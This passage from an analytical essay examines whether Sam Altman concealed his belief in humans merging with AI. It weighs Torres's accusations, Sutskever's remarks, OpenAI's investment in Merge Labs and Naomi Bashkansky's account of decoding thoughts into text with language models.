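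There is some evidence that the relationship with Microsoft affected Altman's choice of words. In "Three Observations", he added a footnote to the term "AGI" saying that he did not mean to "alter or interpret the definitions and processes that define our relationship with Microsoft". He called the footnote silly and said it was there because journalists might otherwise write something silly. The contract evidently made him careful about "AGI", but he still used the term and explained his caution in public, and the footnote did not concern the word "merge".

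The closest thing to testimony is a remark Altman made in January 2023, the month of the Microsoft deal. Truthdig quotes him as saying that the good case for AI was "so unbelievably good that you sound like a really crazy person" for talking about it. So he knew that talking about the far future could hurt his credibility. But he didn't mention merging or say that he was holding anything back. He went straight on to the bad case, in which everyone dies, which a cautious executive would not do to reassure investors.

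Altman never avoided frightening people. According to Platformer, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in 2015, signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025. If he was removing alarming ideas from his public statements to protect the company, he would probably have dropped extinction before brain implants.

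Defenders of the silence theory can answer that leaders were willing to frighten people but not to sound strange. A warning about extinction gives lawmakers something to prevent and makes the speaker sound responsible, while a call to merge with machines asks voters to let somebody alter their bodies and makes the speaker sound odd. This distinction is reasonable, and it could explain why the 2023 essay on OpenAI's website doesn't mention merger. But it doesn't fit Altman's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast that October, when he told a very large audience that a device would someday read their thoughts.

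OpenAI as a whole did not avoid the subject either. In March 2023 Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Patel that some people would choose "to become part AI" to expand their minds and help solve society's hardest problems. When Patel asked whether he would do it himself, he said it was "very tempting". In the same conversation he called Microsoft "a very, very good partner". He repeated the idea of becoming part AI that October, and Business Today (2023) put it in a headline. If OpenAI had a rule against discussing the subject, Sutskever broke it publicly. Altman could still have been keeping his views to himself, since a chief executive has more to lose than a scientist.

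The biggest problem for the silence theory is timing, because the pressure on Altman did not ease after 2021. By August 2025 he was saying that OpenAI would have to spend trillions of dollars on data centers (Fortune, 2025), so he needed investors more than ever. The public was also turning against AI. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". If investors and public opinion had kept him quiet in 2021, they should have had an even stronger effect in this period, but he wrote about the merge again and co-founded Merge Labs.

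Success may have made Altman bolder. In January 2025 he wrote that his hopes for superintelligence sounded "somewhat crazy to even talk about", and added that this was all right because OpenAI had been there before. He also now had a brain-interface company to promote. But commercial interest would explain both his silence and his later speaking, so it is weak evidence of what he believed. The case that he secretly went on believing in merger is circumstantial, based on plausible motives and suggestive dates.

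### Torres's accusation

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote on social media that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres argued in July that Altman wrote this to calm people frightened by layoffs, and that his real aim had not changed since 2017. Torres says this aim is to turn humans into "digital posthumans", bodiless minds that run on computers, and that the elites who make the change will leave everyone else behind.

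Torres has better evidence for this than the old essay alone. In 2018 Altman signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitized when he dies, so his remark about uploading was more than idle talk. And in 2026 he told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* that his definition of winning was that "people crazy uplevel" and that "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us", which Truthdig quotes. Torres is right to object to the word "tools", because it doesn't convey hopes on that scale.

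But "uplevel" might refer to better drugs, genetic changes, implants or very good tutoring rather than uploading, and Altman doesn't say in the quotation which he had in mind. In Truthdig, Torres takes it to mean that Altman wants everyone to become a disembodied mind, which goes well beyond what Altman said. Altman's plans for his own brain after death are weak evidence of what he wants for other people while they are alive.

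The tweet also contradicts "The Merge" less than Torres supposes. Altman recommended merging in 2017 so that machines would not replace people, and a company selling brain implants could use "augment and elevate people" as its slogan. The two conflict only if people who merge are no longer people. Torres believes this about uploading, arguing that a mind that never ages and can copy its memories to others would belong to a new species. That is a serious position, but Altman doesn't hold it, so he could have meant both sincerely.

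Torres also writes that, according to Altman, the people left behind will be enslaved and then eliminated. But Altman's 2016 warning about enslavement concerned humanity as a whole. He made no threat against individuals who declined to merge, and by 2025 he expected many to decline.

Torres is inconsistent about whether chatbot companionship counts as merging with AI. In Truthdig, a few months before the article in *The Nation*, Torres denied that becoming best friends with a chatbot is a true merge. In July, Torres cited a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers used AI for companionship, and treated this as the merge already under way. If companionship counts, Altman's aim is much less radical than Torres claims; otherwise, most of the evidence in the July article doesn't concern merging.

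Altman probably wasn't hiding an ambition to merge with machines. Torres draws on Altman's blog and his interviews with reporters, and Altman left "The Merge" on his blog and helped found a company named after the idea. Torres could fairly answer that Altman can benefit from people forgetting an idea without hiding it, and that very few of ChatGPT's users know what he wrote in 2017. That is a good criticism of what Altman emphasizes, but it doesn't show that his aim stayed the same.

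A change of mind explains more of what Altman said, including his remark in 2023 that his old fear of being left behind was naive. In May 2024 he described another change on his blog. He wrote that OpenAI's founders had first imagined they would create AI and use it to benefit the world, but it now looked as though "other people will use it to create all sorts of amazing things". This describes AI as a product for customers rather than a second species. He called AGI "just another tool" in one sense more than a year before the tweet about tools, though he added that in another sense it was hard not to say "this time it's different".

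Altman seems to have given up the argument that people must either merge with AI or fight it, while keeping his taste for drastic human enhancement. Even a writer who expects the merge soon was unsure of Altman's view. Hyperdimensional notes that he thinks the merge is inevitable, "or at least he did in 2017".

### Why did the idea come back as AGI drew nearer?

The idea of merging returned in 2025 and 2026 even as timelines kept getting shorter, which suggests that short timelines had not ended it. In June 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". Two months later he told reporters at a dinner that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it (Buntz, 2025, *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*). In January 2026 OpenAI joined a funding round for Merge Labs that Bloomberg put at $252 million (SiliconANGLE,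 2026, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*). That July Naomi Bashkansky, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned to join Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text.

Supporters of the timelines explanation can reply, as defenders of implants do, that AI may be speeding up the neuroscience. OpenAI gives this as part of its case in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). It expects AI to accelerate work on biology and devices, and to infer what a person intends from "limited and noisy signals".

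Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, explains how that might work. Conduit records people's brain activity from outside the skull while they write, then trains a model to predict text with a similar meaning from the recording alone. She compares the poor signal to GPS in a city, where a rough position becomes useful once the phone also has a map and a planned route. Here the map is a language model, which draws on what people tend to say and what this person is working on. She reports that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the hours of data, so if going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 brings a certain gain, the next equal gain requires 100,000. Headbands might let Conduit collect that much data, which would be impossible if volunteers needed brain surgery.

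This mechanism is real, and it weakens the objection that AI had outrun brain interfaces. There were early signs of it in 2023. Jeans reports that in the week Altman spoke to Rogan, researchers used AI to decode speech from recordings made outside the skull. Someone who had dismissed merging in 2020 because implants were too slow could reasonably have reconsidered by then. But on this view a shorter wait for powerful AI also means a shorter wait for the interface, so short timelines were at most a good reason to abandon implants that depended on surgeons and regulators, not to abandon merging itself.

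When a language model fills the gaps, what reaches the computer is partly the model's guess about what the person would say. Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when she is making coffee and briefly recalls what she wants to tell a job candidate over lunch the next day. A coding agent picks up the thought, predicts that she will want a particular chart for the conversation, and starts updating it. She finds this magical, and it would be convenient, but the software decides that a passing thought is worth acting on, whereas Musk wanted the person to supply the will.

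Altman's new version of merging is also much more modest than the old one. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that he told reporters at the dinner he "would definitely not sew something to my brain" and perhaps wanted a "read-only" device. Such a device could not be Musk's third layer of the mind. OpenAI's announcement calls brain-computer interfaces a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI and doesn't mention superintelligence or conflict between species. The Debrief's coverage of Merge Labs took that argument from the 2017 essay. Altman had called ChatGPT's voice mode the best computer interface he had ever used, and he can want a headset that reads thoughts as a better interface without believing that anyone's survival depends on it.

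Bashkansky is closer to the old argument. She quotes both Musk and Altman from 2017, and she heads her forecast for 2035 with Musk's hope that the AI would no longer be "other". By then she expects devices that write to the brain, so that working with an AI feels like having another limb, and she presents this as a way for AI to empower people instead of replacing them. Musk and Altman had proposed merging because they thought nobody could choose how superhuman to make AIs, but Bashkansky says that how superhuman this future looks will depend on that choice, and she suggests that people might choose to pace themselves.
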